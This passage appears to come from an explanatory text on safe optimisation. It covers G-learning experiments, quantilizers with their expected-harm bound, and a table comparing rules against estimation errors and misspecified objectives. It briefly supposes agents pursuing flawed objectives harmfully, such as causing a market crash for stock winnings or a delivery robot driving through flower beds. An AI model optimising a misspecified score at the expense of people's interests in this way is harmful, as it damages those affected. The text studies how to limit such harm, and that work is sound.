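On a small grid where moves sometimes slipped sideways and the penalty for each step was also random, G-learning reached accurate values and good policies faster than Q-learning, double Q-learning and the other methods tested. Updating towards the average estimate eventually settles on the wrong values, but it beat ordinary Q-learning at first because Q-learning had to undo early choices based on very little data.

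G-learning also helped in a task where the penalty for walking off a cliff is five times the penalty for taking a step. The agent took a random action 10% of the time while learning. With Q-learning, it soon learned the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and kept falling off. With G-learning, it stayed further from the edge early on, because the soft targets gave low values to places where a random move would bring a large penalty.

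The best k ranged from 0.001 to 0.000001 across the tasks, so k needs tuning. If b grows too slowly, the agent keeps training on poor actions it could already rule out. Once b is large, the target is almost the ordinary maximum, so any remaining errors have their usual effect. These experiments stored a separate value for every state-action pair, which avoids the errors that neural networks add.

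### Choosing at random from the top

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are meant to limit harm even when the objective is wrong. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A q-quantilizer, as *when to use quantilization* defines it, ranks the actions of a base policy by expected score and takes a random one from the top fraction q. With q = 10%, each action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as before, and the rest are never taken. If harm is a cost that is never negative, this gives

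expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base policy

If the base policy does $1 of damage per task on average, a 10% quantilizer does at most $10 per task on average, even if the score ignores that damage. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million tasks, the quantilizer causes at most one in 100,000 tasks.

Best-of-10 has the same limit, but it often has to choose from a poor batch. In the example with 1,000 responses, best-of-10 returns a good response 64% of the time, while a 10% quantilizer does so 99% of the time. Taylor proved that no other rule gets a higher expected score under the same worst-case limit if the designer knows only a bound on the base policy's average harm. However, a quantilizer has to sample and rank many actions to find the cutoff.

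The bound is useful only if the base policy is already safe enough. *when to use quantilization* suggests why a human teacher's behaviour might be a good base. Teachers may leave some failures out of a reward, but they should remember to include the mistakes they often make themselves. They are more likely to leave out mistakes they rarely make, and the bound keeps those fairly rare.

Repeated decisions weaken the protection. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of five steps with q = 10%, a particular sequence of actions can become 100,000 times as likely as under the base policy. Quantilizing once over complete plans avoids this, but requires a base policy that generates complete plans.

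A quantilizer also fails if the highest-scoring actions are mostly harmful. Suppose the delivery robot's base policy takes each of its three routes equally often. With q = ⅓, the robot always drives through the flower beds. With q = ⅔, it takes the flower beds and the pavement equally often, which gives an average true value of 7.0, compared with 5.3 for the base policy.

*explained simply quantilizers* describes quantilization as trading some capability for safety, with q setting the balance. Even when the scores are perfectly accurate, a 10% quantilizer takes a random action from the top tenth instead of the best one. It also cannot select a good action that the base policy would never produce.

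### Which errors each rule addresses

| Rule | Equal noise | Uneven noise | Actions outside the data | Misspecification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of two critics, or average minus disagreement | Ranks no better than a plain average | Helps if the critics' errors differ | Helps where the critics disagree | No help |
| CARE-VI | Reduces overestimation in training | Helps if the critics' errors differ | Helps where the critics disagree | No help |
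| KL penalty | Gives up some value | Helps unless a few errors are very large | Keeps them rare if the base policy rarely takes them | Helps if the base policy is safe and the penalty is strong |
| Chi-squared sampling | Gives up some value | Limits the effect of very large errors | Keeps them rare if the base policy rarely takes them | Helps if the base policy is safe and the penalty is strong |
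| Fence selection | Gives up some value | Helps if few candidates are overrated | Helps if few candidates are overrated | Helps only if harmful actions score unusually high |
| Gradual greediness | Reduces overestimation early in training | Reduces overestimation early in training | No help once the agent is greedy | No help |
| Quantilizer | Gives up some value | Makes no action more than 1/q times as likely | Excludes actions the base policy never takes | Limits expected harm to 1/q times the base policy's |
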